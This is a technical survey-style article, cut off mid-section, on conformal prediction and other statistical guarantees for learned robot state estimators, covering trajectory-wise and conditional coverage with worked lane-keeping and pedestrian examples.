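# Formal guarantees for learned state estimators in the regions where they are reliable

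## Learned state estimators and what a statistical guarantee says about them

A robot acts on quantities that it cannot observe directly. Its state consists of the true physical quantities that matter for controlling it, which for a vehicle include position, heading and speed. A state estimator estimates the state from observations such as camera images and laser range readings. Engineers long built estimators from explicit models of motion and sensor noise (the Kalman filter is the best-known example). Many newer robots use a learned state estimator, in which a neural network trained on examples does all or much of the estimation. Nobody can tell from the network's weights how wrong its next estimate will be.

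Formal guarantees for learned estimators come mostly from statistics. Engineers run the estimator on cases where they know the true state, record its errors, and compute a bound that has a stated probability of holding for the next error. The leading method is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their students developed from the late 1990s. In its basic form, the guarantee holds on average over all situations, but estimators are seldom equally accurate in all of them. One that relies on a camera may do well at noon and badly in low sun. Researchers are therefore interested in guarantees that hold only inside a trusted region, the situations where designers expect the estimator to work. Outside that region, a more cautious controller or a human takes over.

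When a vehicle estimates its position in the lane from a forward camera, the estimate is a number, and the error is the distance between that number and the true position. A vehicle approaching a person who is about to cross the road can't tell from any single image where the person is heading or how fast they could move. In *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), such a vehicle keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over what it cannot observe. The belief might put 70% on a pedestrian and 30% on a Segway rider. When the person moves, Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by how likely that movement is for that type, then rescales the results so they sum to one. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) adds nine possible destinations along the road edge, so that the belief also covers what the person intends. The physical state and the belief together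 form the information state, which in that example takes 18 numbers: five for the vehicle, two for the person and eleven for the belief.

### The loop from estimate to action and back

At each step the camera produces an image that depends on the vehicle's state. The network turns the image into an estimate, a controller turns the estimate into a steering command, and the command moves the vehicle to a new state, where the camera produces the next image. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) models the estimate as the true quantity plus an error term, which covers everything that is hard to model, from the optics to the network itself. The vehicle's motion and the controller are known, so a bound on the error makes it possible to reason about the rest of the system. The alternative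 is to model the camera itself. Physics-based camera and laser models are tractable but miss effects such as reflected rays. Learned image generators capture more, but they are hard to verify pixel by pixel, and it is doubtful how well they represent the real environment.

In a closed loop, an error in one estimate affects the images used for later ones. If an estimate is 30 cm too far left, the controller steers right and the vehicle ends up off-centre. The next image then comes from a part of the lane where the training set may have few examples.

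The vehicle cannot detect any of this by checking its error, because the error is the difference between the estimate and the true value, which the vehicle does not have. An outside source supplies the true value only during calibration. That source may be a survey-grade positioning system or people marking images by hand, which is one source of the known positions in *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation* (2025). The pedestrian case is a little different because the person's next movement does become visible, but only a moment after the vehicle has committed to its own. Many networks also output a confidence figure with the estimate, but *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation* (2026) notes that such figures do not ensure that the truth lies in the reported region with any particular probability.

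### Two meanings of reliable inference

For the lane-keeping vehicle, inference is reliable when the estimation error stays within a bound, say 40 cm. For the vehicle facing the pedestrian, it is reliable when the belief assigns more than negligible probability to what the pedestrian does next.

Hu and colleagues give each type of person a set of possible movements, at up to 2 metres per second for a pedestrian and up to 8 for a Segway rider. The vehicle guards against all of a type's movements only when that type's probability is at or above a threshold, 0.2 in their example. The inference hypothesis is the assumption that the person's actual movement always belongs to at least one type at or above the threshold.

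The inference hypothesis concerns how a person moves, so a small error in estimating the person's type is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to hold. If a vehicle assigns 75% to "pedestrian" and 25% to "rider" when the person is riding, its best guess is wrong, but the hypothesis holds because the vehicle still guards against movement at 8 metres per second. If the vehicle has correctly settled on "pedestrian", the hypothesis still fails when the pedestrian breaks into a run at 4 metres per second.

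In a simplified version of the road crossing, Hu and colleagues ran 1,000 randomized trials with a simulated person who respected the hypothesis, and the vehicle failed in none. When they let the person make movements of types that the vehicle considered as little as 5% likely, the failure rate rose to 3.3%.

Estimation error and the inference hypothesis require different statistical tools, because the error is a number, while the hypothesis either holds or fails in a given run.

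### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Split conformal prediction uses a list of measured errors to bound the next one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the general procedure, which needs a trained estimator and a calibration set of n cases that have known true states and were not used in training.

1. For each calibration case, compute a nonconformity score, a number for how badly the estimate missed the truth. For the lane-keeping vehicle this can simply be the error in metres.
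2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an allowed miss rate alpha and take the score at position ceil((n+1)(1−alpha)), that is, (n+1)(1−alpha) rounded up.
4. In operation, report every state whose score would be no larger than that one.

With 99 calibration errors and alpha = 0.05, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 40 cm, the vehicle reports its estimate plus or minus 40 cm.

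The proof depends on where the new, unseen error ranks among the 99 calibration errors, assuming no two errors are equal. If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration error only in places 96 to 100, so the chance of a miss is 5%, and coverage, the probability that the true state lies in the reported set, is 95%. The proof doesn't depend on the network or the shape of its error distribution. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) makes this point about networks that estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from images.

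"Of the same kind" here means that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, so reordering them in any way would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cases picked at random, without replacement, from a fixed pool. Ninety-nine consecutive frames from one drive are not exchangeable with a new case, because neighbouring frames share the same light and stretch of road and have nearly the same error. The 99 errors should come from 99 separate drives, one frame from each, and the new frame should come from another drive chosen in the same way.

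Very small calibration sets give no usable bound. At alpha = 0.05, the minimum is 19 cases, and the bound is then the largest of the 19 errors. With 18 cases, the formula requires a 19th error, which does not exist, so the bound is infinite.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows how a planner can use such a bound. A simulated robot must pass within 0.6 units of two places that it locates only through noisy sensors. Calibration yields a bound C on the sensor error that is meant to hold 95% of the time. The planner looks for a path that passes within 0.6 − C of each sensed location. If the sensor error is at most C, the triangle inequality ensures that this path also passes within 0.6 of each true location. In 500 repetitions for each calibration set size, the bound held 96.3% of the time with 100 samples, 94.7% with 500 and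 95.7% with 1,000.

Each of those repetitions drew a fresh calibration set, and the 95% is an average over those sets. An engineer has only one calibration set, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) stresses that an unlucky one can give poor coverage. For independent cases without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of coverage across calibration sets. With 99 errors and alpha = 0.05, it is Beta(95, 5), with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. Roughly one calibration set in forty gives a bound with real coverage below 90%. With 999 errors, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

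An engineer who wants more assurance about a particular set of 99 errors can use a larger error than the 95th as the bound. The probability that the largest error covers less than 95% of new cases is 0.95^99, or about 0.6%.

### Bounding a failure rate

That last calculation is a special case of a more general bound, the one that suits yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose that N independent trials end in k failures, where a failure may be a collision or a breach of the inference hypothesis. Choose beta, the acceptable chance that the bound is wrong, and find the smallest epsilon for which

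sum over i from 0 to k of C(N, i) · epsilon^i · (1 − epsilon)^(N − i) ≤ beta

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of N. The left-hand side is the lower tail of the binomial distribution, which is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate were epsilon. If the true rate were higher than epsilon, the probability of seeing k or fewer failures would be below beta. This epsilon is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound.

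With no failures, the sum has a single term and the condition becomes (1 − epsilon)^N ≤ beta. For 1,000 trials and beta = 0.01, epsilon is 1 − 0.01^(1/1000), or about 0.46%. One failure in the 1,000 trials raises it to about 0.66%, and five failures raise it to about 1.3%, well above the observed 0.5%. Cutting beta a thousandfold, to 0.00001, raises the failure-free bound only to about 1.1%. To certify a failure rate of at most one in a million at beta = 0.01 takes about 4.6 million trials without a failure, which is why most such certificates come from simulators.

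Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use this bound to certify safe regions computed by a neural network. They interpret beta as the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. They also prove that split conformal prediction reduces to the same kind of sampling argument.

The trials must be independent and come from one distribution. *CORE-RL* (2026), which bounds the failure probability of trained control policies, resets the simulator to a new random starting state and redraws all the noise for every episode. This is harder with a physical robot, because twenty runs on one afternoon share the same weather and the same slight camera misalignment.

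The bound also applies only to the population that the trials came from. Hu and colleagues recorded no failures in 1,000 trials with people who respected the inference hypothesis. As calculated above, this gives a failure rate of at most 0.46% for such people, at 99% confidence. Among people who violated the hypothesis, whom the bound did not cover, the observed failure rate was seven times the bound.

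### What "distribution-free" promises

Statisticians call these methods distribution-free because they do not require the errors to be Gaussian or follow any other known distribution. The guarantee holds even if the estimator is inaccurate, and it holds for the sample size available, not only in the limit of infinite data. This is very useful for neural networks, because the distribution of their errors is unknown.

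The whole argument still depends on the assumption of exchangeability, which is easily violated. *CLEAR* (2025) points out that a shift in the inputs alone can ruin coverage, even if the relation between inputs and truth stays the same. A lane camera calibrated in summer and used in winter faces such a shift.

A valid bound can still be too large to be useful. For a bad estimator, it may be wider than the lane. The guarantee also doesn't limit how large the error is in the 5% of cases where it exceeds the bound, or where those cases occur. They could cluster at tunnel exits, as long as the rate averaged over all cases stays within 5%.

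### From an error bound to safe behaviour

Engineers use error bounds to support safety claims in two main ways. One is to compute reachable sets, each of which contains every state the system can be in at a given time under stated error bounds. If none of the sets up to the end of a manoeuvre contains an unsafe state, the manoeuvre is safe as long as those bounds hold. The other is to use a safety filter, which, as *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines it, monitors the system continuously and adjusts its planned actions when they could end in a catastrophic failure. Otherwise, the filter leaves the ordinary controller's actions unchanged.

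A filter that works from a wrong position will approve wrong actions, so *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds among a filter's requirements. Reachable sets require such bounds at every step of the manoeuvre, but the split conformal bound worked out above covers only one image. At ten images a second, a 5% miss rate per image means one miss every two seconds on average.

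## Calibrating estimation error over a whole run

Suppose the lane-keeping vehicle takes nine seconds to pass a parked lorry. At ten images a second, it makes 90 position estimates, each with a 95% chance of lying within its error bound. If misses at different steps were independent, only 0.95^90 of runs, or about 1%, would have no misses. If each run had misses either at every step or at none, 95% would have no misses. The per-step bound allows both cases, and even allows at least one miss in every run. A safety argument about the whole manoeuvre therefore needs trajectory-wise coverage, which is the probability that the true state lies in the reported sets at every step of a run.

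### Why a run counts as one calibration case

The 90 errors of a run are not exchangeable, because they come from consecutive frames of one drive. Neighbouring images share the same light and road, steering on a wrong estimate changes the next image, and many estimators carry part of their last estimate into the new one.

Whole runs are exchangeable if an engineer draws the starting position, road and weather in the same way for each one, however the errors within a run behave. The errors may drift, come in bursts or grow with time. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) follows earlier work in using complete runs as the calibration cases. This approach needs more data, because nine seconds of driving with 90 known positions count as a single case.

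Treating every step of one long drive as a separate case often works better than expected. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, bound the resulting loss of coverage. Their bound uses a switch coefficient, which measures how much the distribution of the series changes when a block of steps is removed and the remaining early and late stretches are swapped. In the simplest case, the statistics of the series do not change over time, steps more than tau apart are independent, and the estimator uses only the current image. The loss of coverage with n calibration steps is then at most tau/(n+1). If lane errors take five seconds (50 steps) to become independent, calibrating on an hour's drive reduces coverage by at most 0.14 percentage points, and calibrating on one minute reduces it by at most 8.3 points.

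But this result covers only the next step of the same drive, and it requires the true position at every earlier step. It does not extend to a different drive or to 90 steps at once.

### Three ways to bound ninety errors at once

The oldest method calibrates each step separately and joins the results with a union bound: the probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. To keep the total at 5%, each of the 90 steps gets a miss rate of 0.05/90, or about 0.056%. The split conformal formula then gives a finite bound only if the number of calibration runs is at least

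T/alpha − 1 = 90/0.05 − 1 = 1,799

where T is the number of steps. With exactly 1,799 runs, the bound at each step is the largest error that any run produced at that step, so one freak measurement can set it. The union bound is also wasteful because misses cluster. If the sun blinds the camera for two seconds, 20 estimates may miss, and the union bound counts 20 failures although only one run has failed.

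A simpler method uses the largest error in each run as that run's nonconformity score. All 90 errors in a run lie within a bound exactly when the largest one does, so ordinary split conformal prediction on these scores gives trajectory-wise coverage. The method needs at least (1 − alpha)/alpha calibration runs, or 19 at alpha = 0.05, however long the runs are. With 1,799 runs, the bound would be the 1,710th smallest score, which leaves out the 89 runs with the largest scores.

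Nineteen runs is a bare minimum. By the beta distribution given earlier, about one in seven sets of 19 runs yields a bound whose actual coverage is below 90%. Using the largest score from 90 independent runs as the bound gives 99% confidence that coverage is at least 95%.

The largest-error score gives every step the same bound, which is inefficient if errors follow a pattern in time. Cleaveland and colleagues worked on forecasts, where errors usually grow the further ahead the forecast reaches, so the last step would set the bound for all the others. They multiply the error at each step by a weight before taking the maximum:

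score = max(w_1 · error_1, ..., w_T · error_T)

If C is the conformal bound on this score, the error at step t is at most C/w_t. Suppose a run has two steps with typical errors of 10 cm and 40 cm. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 make both weighted errors 8 cm. If calibration gives C = 12 cm, the bounds are 15 cm and 60 cm, whereas an unweighted score would give about 60 cm for both.

An optimization program picks the weights that minimize C on one part of the runs, and the other part supplies the calibration scores. The split is necessary because fitting the weights to the calibration runs would make those runs' scores smaller than the score of a new run.

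Cleaveland and colleagues tested the time-weighted bounds on a network that predicts a simulated pedestrian's path over 20 steps, or 2.5 seconds. Over 100 random splits of the data, the bounds covered 95.6% of runs on average, close to the 95% target. The union bound covered 99.5%, with much larger regions. For the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter over 25 steps, the time-weighted bounds covered 95.3% and the union bound 99.3%.

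Pang and Margellos (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error*, fit the bounds to the steps better by subtracting an offset from each error instead of multiplying it by a weight. The offsets come from the narrowest tube that contains the required share of the first half of the runs. On four data sets, including drone flights and British Covid case counts, the resulting regions were 14% to 17% smaller than those from time weights. The optimization was also far faster, taking 0.12 seconds on one data set instead of more than 9,000. Time weights remain in use, for instance in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), which uses them instead of a union bound. Bounds set by region fit better where errors depend more on the vehicle's location than on elapsed time.

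None of these methods bounds the error between images, and at 50 km/h the vehicle moves 1.4 metres from one image to the next. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) points out that the largest error at the sampled times never exceeds the largest error in continuous time, so a bound calibrated on samples may be too small. Its remedy uses runs recorded at a higher rate and an assumption about how much error those recordings still miss.

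### What a Kalman filter adds

Time weights are fixed in advance, so the tenth step gets the same bound in every run, whether the lane markings are clear or covered by snow. A Kalman filter recomputes its uncertainty at every step, and *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein, 2026) uses that uncertainty to shape the conformal region.

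The filter keeps a mean, its estimate of the state, and a covariance, a matrix that describes how far and in which directions the true state is likely to lie from the mean. At each step, the filter moves the mean forward with a motion model and updates the covariance, increasing it to allow for disturbances. It then corrects the mean by comparing the new observation with the predicted one, and reduces the covariance according to how informative the observation is.

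If the motion and the sensor are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the model is correct, the covariance gives exact confidence regions. Real systems seldom meet these conditions, and the regions can then be much too small or too large. Weisman and colleagues therefore use the mean and covariance as information about the state without assuming that they describe its distribution correctly. They use calibration runs with known true states to determine how large the region has to be, and they propose three ways to build it.

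The rescaled Gaussian region keeps the filter's own ellipse and changes only its size. It measures the error by the squared Mahalanobis distance,

d² = (s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m)

where s is the true state, m the filter's mean and Σ its covariance. An error of 40 cm counts for little when the filter is very uncertain and for a lot when it is not. For a Gaussian with two state variables, d² is at most 5.99 in 95% of cases. The nonconformity score is d² − 5.99, and calibration adds a correction to the limit. A correction of 6 would raise the limit to 11.99 and stretch the ellipse by about 41% in every direction. This construction needs no training, so every available run can go into calibration.

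The learned quantile region can be lopsided. A network receives the mean and covariance and outputs a boundary for each of many directions (128 in the main experiments). The region is everything inside all the boundaries. The score is the largest distance by which the true state crosses any boundary, and calibration moves all the boundaries outwards or inwards by the same amount. The region is always convex, which is a drawback when the state could be in either of two separate places. For example, a sensor that measures only the square of a position cannot distinguish +2 from −2, and a convex region that includes both must include everything between them.

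The Gaussian mixture region can have separate pieces. The network turns the mean and covariance into a weighted sum of Gaussians (ten in the experiments). The score is the negative logarithm of the density at the true state, and the region contains every state whose density is above a calibrated level. Both networks need training runs separate from the calibration runs.

Each construction allows two kinds of guarantee. Sample-wise calibration computes a separate correction for every step from the scores of all calibration runs at that step, and gives at least 95% coverage at each step individually. Trajectory-wise calibration uses the largest score in each run and applies one correction throughout. The regions still change size from step to step because the covariance does. The covariance thus replaces the time weights, and in a nonlinear system it can also depend on the observations in the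 current run.

Both guarantees require exchangeable runs. Weisman and colleagues also suggest that an engineer may calibrate with one Kalman-type filter and deploy another if both use the same model of the system. Their proof does not support this, because it assumes one fixed filter, and a different filter would produce scores with a different distribution.

### How the conformalized filters performed

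The first experiments used simulated systems with a single state variable, runs of 100 steps and alpha = 0.05. With linear motion, the filter's own 95% intervals missed about 5% of states, whether the noise was Gaussian or heavier-tailed. They missed 15.8% in a nonlinear system whose sensor measured the square of the state. When the filter also had the wrong motion model, they missed 90.8%. Sample-wise calibration of the rescaled Gaussian region brought the miss rate to about 5% in all four cases. With the wrong motion model, reaching that rate required intervals 3.1 times as wide as the filter's own for the rescaled Gaussian region, but 1.3 times as wide for the learned quantile region.

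When the rescaled Gaussian region was calibrated over whole trajectories, it missed in 4.7% to 5.0% of runs. A union bound on the same region gave intervals at most 10% wider than trajectory-wise calibration did. But the union bound needs far more data, with at least 1,999 calibration runs for 100 steps, and Weisman and colleagues used a data set of 10,000 runs for it instead of 1,000.

In these one-dimensional tests, using the covariance barely changed the width of the trajectory-wise bounds. The plain largest-error score, which ignores the covariance, gave intervals within about 2% of the width of the rescaled Gaussian ones. This is unsurprising for the linear systems, because the covariance of a linear filter soon settles to a constant. The learned quantile region gave intervals about a quarter narrower in the two nonlinear cases, but 12% to 21% wider in the linear ones.

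Cleaveland and colleagues' time weights gave intervals that were 9% to 52% wider than those from the unweighted score and missed 0.4% to 3.4% of runs. Weisman and colleagues attribute this to using 10% of the runs to fit the weights. That can't be the whole explanation, because calibration should bring the miss rate close to 5% for any weights chosen beforehand.

The filter's output mattered more in systems with several state variables. Each run of these systems had 50 steps. Training used 1,000 runs and calibration used 800, except that the rescaled Gaussian region used all 1,800 for calibration. The systems included a pendulum, tracked with two nonlinear versions of the Kalman filter, and the Lorenz system, which has three state variables and is chaotic, meaning that small differences grow quickly. The table gives the share of states outside the filter's own 95% region, then the size of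 each trajectory-wise region relative to the filter's own.

| System | States missed by the filter's own region | Rescaled Gaussian | Learned quantile | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Gaussian noise | 4.7% | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Pendulum, extended Kalman filter | 14.1% | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Pendulum, unscented Kalman filter | 62.1% | 7.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Lorenz system | 41.5% | 21.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

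A region that must hold for a whole run has to be larger than one that holds for a single step. In three dimensions, a volume ratio of 6 means about 1.8 times the extent in each direction, and a ratio of 21 means about 2.8 times. On the Lorenz system, networks given the observations instead of the filter's mean and covariance produced regions about 23 times the size of the filter's own, nearly four times as large as the two learned regions in the table.

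The three constructions missed between 3.5% and 6.25% of runs. Each test set had 200 runs, so chance alone moves the measured rate by about 1.5 percentage points. Computation was fast enough to be practical. On the Lorenz system, the Gaussian mixture took 1.9 milliseconds per estimate and the rescaled Gaussian region took 0.16 milliseconds.

None of these experiments involved a camera or a learned perception network, and no state had more than three variables. The guarantee also covers only as many steps as the calibration runs, so a filter calibrated on runs of 50 steps has no certified region at step 51.

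### A state that nobody reveals

All the methods so far calibrate once, before deployment. Online conformal methods keep adjusting their sets during operation, which would be valuable for a robot whose surroundings change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the best-known one. After each prediction the true answer arrives, and the algorithm updates its working miss rate:

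alpha_(t+1) = alpha_t + gamma · (alpha − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the last set missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and gamma is a small step size. With alpha = 0.05 and gamma = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.00475, which widens the following sets. A hit raises it by 0.00025, so 19 hits cancel one miss. If the working rate falls below zero, the set includes every possible answer and cannot miss, so the rate rises again. Because the rate stays within narrow limits, the long-run frequency of misses must approach 5%, whatever the data.

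That guarantee converges too slowly to be useful over a single manoeuvre. After T steps, the frequency of misses is within (max(alpha_1, 1 − alpha_1) + gamma)/(T · gamma) of alpha, where alpha_1 is the starting rate. For 90 steps and a starting rate of 0.05, this bound is 2.1, which rules nothing out because a frequency cannot exceed 1. The bound takes 19,100 steps, or about 32 minutes of driving, to shrink to one percentage point. Even then, the misses could all fall in the same few manoeuvres.

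Weisman and colleagues point out a more basic obstacle, which is that miss_t is unknown when the state is hidden. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock market volatility, where the next day's prices show whether each prediction missed. The lane-keeping vehicle has no true position to compare with its estimate, so the update has no input. Comparing each estimate with the next image does not solve this, because if a knock has shifted the camera sideways, the images and estimates can agree while every estimated position is wrong by the same amount.

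Several methods need less feedback, but all of them still require some access to the truth. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) deals with the case where the true answer is revealed only if the reported set contains it. A vehicle that never observes its true position does not get even this partial feedback.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, study a setting where the algorithm observes the true value only occasionally. Their robot arm learns a wiping task from a human, and it sees the correct action only when the human steps in or the robot asks. If it sees the correct action with probability p, the algorithm divides each correction by p to make up for the steps without one. The error bound also involves dividing by p, so it becomes useless as p approaches zero. Zhao and colleagues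 acknowledge that robot deployments are finite, whereas their guarantee concerns the long run. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, also aim at long-term coverage. Surveyed markers along a road could supply occasional true positions for the lane-keeping vehicle. In a tunnel without markers, p would be zero, even though the estimator may well need correcting there.

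Another option is to use an imperfect substitute for the truth, such as a position from satellite navigation. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) studies feedback that may be wrong, and cites an earlier result that noisy labels in an ordinary calibration set make conformal sets too large, which is safer than too small. But the sets could become too small if the substitute has the same errors as the estimator. For example, a position computed afterwards from the same images could be wrong in the same way, so some sets that miss the true position would be counted as containing it.

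*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) relies least on feedback. At each step, its algorithm either reports a set or requests the true answer, so it never checks a set it has reported. It makes these requests at random, which gives an unbiased estimate of how well every candidate threshold would have done. Over T steps it makes about T^(2/3) requests, and expected coverage falls short of its target by an amount that shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3). Requests would take up 1% of a million steps, but about 20 steps of a 90-step manoeuvre. At each of those 20 steps, the vehicle would need a source of true positions and would have no region to act on. The proof also assumes that the sequence of inputs and answers is fixed in advance, whereas the vehicle's steering helps to determine its next position and image.

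## How reliability differs across states and observations

Trajectory-wise coverage is still an average over runs. Suppose 95% of the lane-keeping vehicle's runs take place in clear conditions, where 1% have a miss, and 5% take place with blurred images, where 60% have a miss. The overall miss rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% = 3.95%

which satisfies a 95% guarantee. Yet the estimator fails in most of the blurred runs, and these account for three quarters of all misses. The average also depends on the mix of conditions. If winter doubles the share of blurred runs to 10%, the overall miss rate rises to 6.9%, although the estimator is exactly as good as before.

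Marginal coverage is the probability that the reported set contains the true state, averaged over all situations. Conditional coverage is that probability given one particular observation, such as a specific image. Barber, Candès and colleagues illustrate the difference in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) with a doctor who predicts how patients will respond to a drug. The predicted ranges could be right for 95% of patients and wrong for every patient under 25.

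Such gaps occur in ordinary data. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calibrated a spam filter to a 5% miss rate on a standard collection of 4,601 messages. Over eight random splits of the data, the filter's prediction sets left out the correct label for 3.6% of legitimate emails and 9.1% of spam.

A low average miss rate limits how common bad conditions can be. With an overall miss rate of 3.95%, Markov's inequality implies that at most 6.6% of runs occur in conditions where the miss rate is 60% or more. Knowing the variance of the miss rate across conditions tightens this limit, to exactly 5% in the blur example. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) gives lower bounds on conditional coverage and proposes the variance of that coverage as a diagnostic. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*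 (2025) proposes a target between marginal and conditional coverage. But an engineer who knows that bad conditions are rare still has to identify them.

### Why errors vary

Many causes of error are physical and recur at the same states. During a 10-millisecond exposure, a car at 50 km/h moves 14 cm and a car at 100 km/h moves 28 cm, so images blur more at higher speeds. A laser beam that meets a shop window at a shallow angle may bounce off the glass and return from another object, which makes the measured range too long. Training data are also uneven. People mostly drive near the middle of the lane, so a data set of their driving contains few images from the lane's edges. Geng and colleagues therefore calibrate each region of the state space separately, with boundaries that an optimizer can choose.

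The reliability of a belief about a person depends heavily on how long the encounter has lasted. In Hu's road crossing, a person standing at the kerb could be heading for any of nine destinations. Standing still is about equally likely whichever destination they have, so Bayes' rule leaves the belief almost unchanged. After they take a few steps, most of the probability may be on one destination.

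One remedy is to let the width of the bound vary. Lindemann and colleagues describe a nonconformity score that divides each error by a second network's forecast of its size. If the forecasts are 10 cm for a clear image and 40 cm for a blurred one, and calibration gives a factor of 2, the bounds are 20 cm and 80 cm. This helps if the forecasts are good, but the guarantee is still marginal. If errors in blurred images are typically 2 metres, most of them exceed the 80 cm bound. Calibration may not correct this, because blurred images are too small a share of all the images.

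### Why no method can cover every observation

Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* that no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution and still report useful sets. Vovk proved a version of the same result.

The argument compares two situations that produce the same calibration data. Suppose one image in a million shows the sun directly behind a certain road sign. A calibration set of 1,000 images has a 99.9% chance of containing no such image. In the first situation, the estimator is as accurate on these images as on any others. In the second, its output on them is worthless, and the vehicle is equally likely to be anywhere across a lane 3.5 metres wide.

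A method with 95% conditional coverage has to work in both situations. In the second, its sets for these images must include, on average, 95% of the lane width, or 3.3 metres. The method almost always receives the same calibration data in the first situation as in the second, so its sets must be about as wide there too, even though the estimator is accurate. The same argument works for any other kind of image that is rare enough, and every image belongs to some such kind, so the sets have to be wide everywhere.

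*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a short modern proof. If the state has a bounded range, the average size of the sets must be at least 1 − alpha times that range at every observation that has zero probability of recurring exactly. With alpha = 0.05, a method could match this bound by ignoring the image and reporting the whole lane 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise. If the range is unbounded, the average size is infinite.

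The theorem does not apply to observations that recur exactly, because an engineer can calibrate on the repeats, but camera images practically never recur. Assumptions about the distribution also help. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the textbook interval for linear regression has exact conditional coverage if the relation is linear and the noise is Gaussian. Lei and Wasserman show that if the distribution varies smoothly, coverage at each observation can approach the target as the data grow. Nobody can check either assumption for a neural network's errors on camera images.

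Barber and colleagues examined a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group of observations that makes up at least a share delta of all cases. Ordinary conformal prediction meets it if the overall miss rate is at most alpha × delta, where alpha is the 5% miss rate allowed in each group, because even if all the misses fall in one group of share delta, that group's miss rate is at most alpha. This means 99.5% marginal coverage for groups of 10%, and 99.75% for groups of 5%, such as the blurred runs. Coverage of 99.75% takes at least 399 calibration runs and gives every clear run a bound wide enough for blur. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better, because the requirement covers every possible group, including ones that nobody has thought of.

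The requirement becomes achievable when the collection of groups is simple enough. Coverage within groups defined by two numbers, such as speed and the height of the sun, requires far less data than coverage among all images within some distance of any given image. If an image consists of a million pixel values, the groups of nearby images are so varied that the negative result still holds with up to 499,999 calibration cases, at least for methods that must work for all exchangeable data.

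### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

Mondrian conformal prediction divides the cases into non-overlapping groups and runs split conformal prediction separately in each. A blurred run then gets its bound only from blurred calibration runs. In the example, the bound for blurred runs grows until at most 5% of them have a miss. The bound for clear runs can shrink, because their miss rate is allowed to rise from 1% to 5%. Lei and Wasserman explain that the impossibility result does not rule this out because each group has a positive probability, so the calibration set can contain many cases from it.

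Guaranteeing reliability for each group separately takes more data, because the minimum of 19 cases at alpha = 0.05 now applies to each group. If 5% of runs are blurred, it takes 380 runs on average to collect 19 blurred ones. Vovk advises against groups with fewer than about 100 cases, and collecting 100 blurred runs would take 2,000 runs on average. The number of groups also grows quickly as conditions are combined. Four conditions with three levels each give 81 groups, which would need 8,100 runs at 100 per group, even if all groups are equally common.

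Engineers can reduce this drawback by collecting extra runs in rare conditions, because the guarantee for blur depends only on blurred runs. The extra runs must resemble the blurred runs that will occur in operation. Engineers must also choose the groups before they look at the calibration errors. If they define a group around cases that happened to have small errors, the bound for that group will be too small for new cases.

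Real conditions often overlap, as when a vehicle drives through a tunnel at night. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, developed a method that allows this. They start from the fact that exact conditional coverage is equivalent to

E[f(X) · (covered − (1 − alpha))] = 0 for every function f

Here X is the observation, and "covered" is 1 if the set contains the true state and 0 otherwise. A non-negative f reweights the cases. The condition is marginal coverage at exactly 1 − alpha if f is 1 everywhere, and coverage in tunnels if f is 1 in tunnels and 0 elsewhere. No useful method can satisfy it for every f, so Gibbs and colleagues require it only for a chosen class of functions.

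For a list of groups, their method replaces the single bound with a sum of one number per group, so a night-time image from a tunnel gets the night number plus the tunnel number. Quantile regression finds these numbers from the calibration scores and a trial score for the new case. Coverage in each group is then at least 1 − alpha, and it exceeds 1 − alpha by at most

(number of groups) / ((n + 1) · (share of cases in the group))

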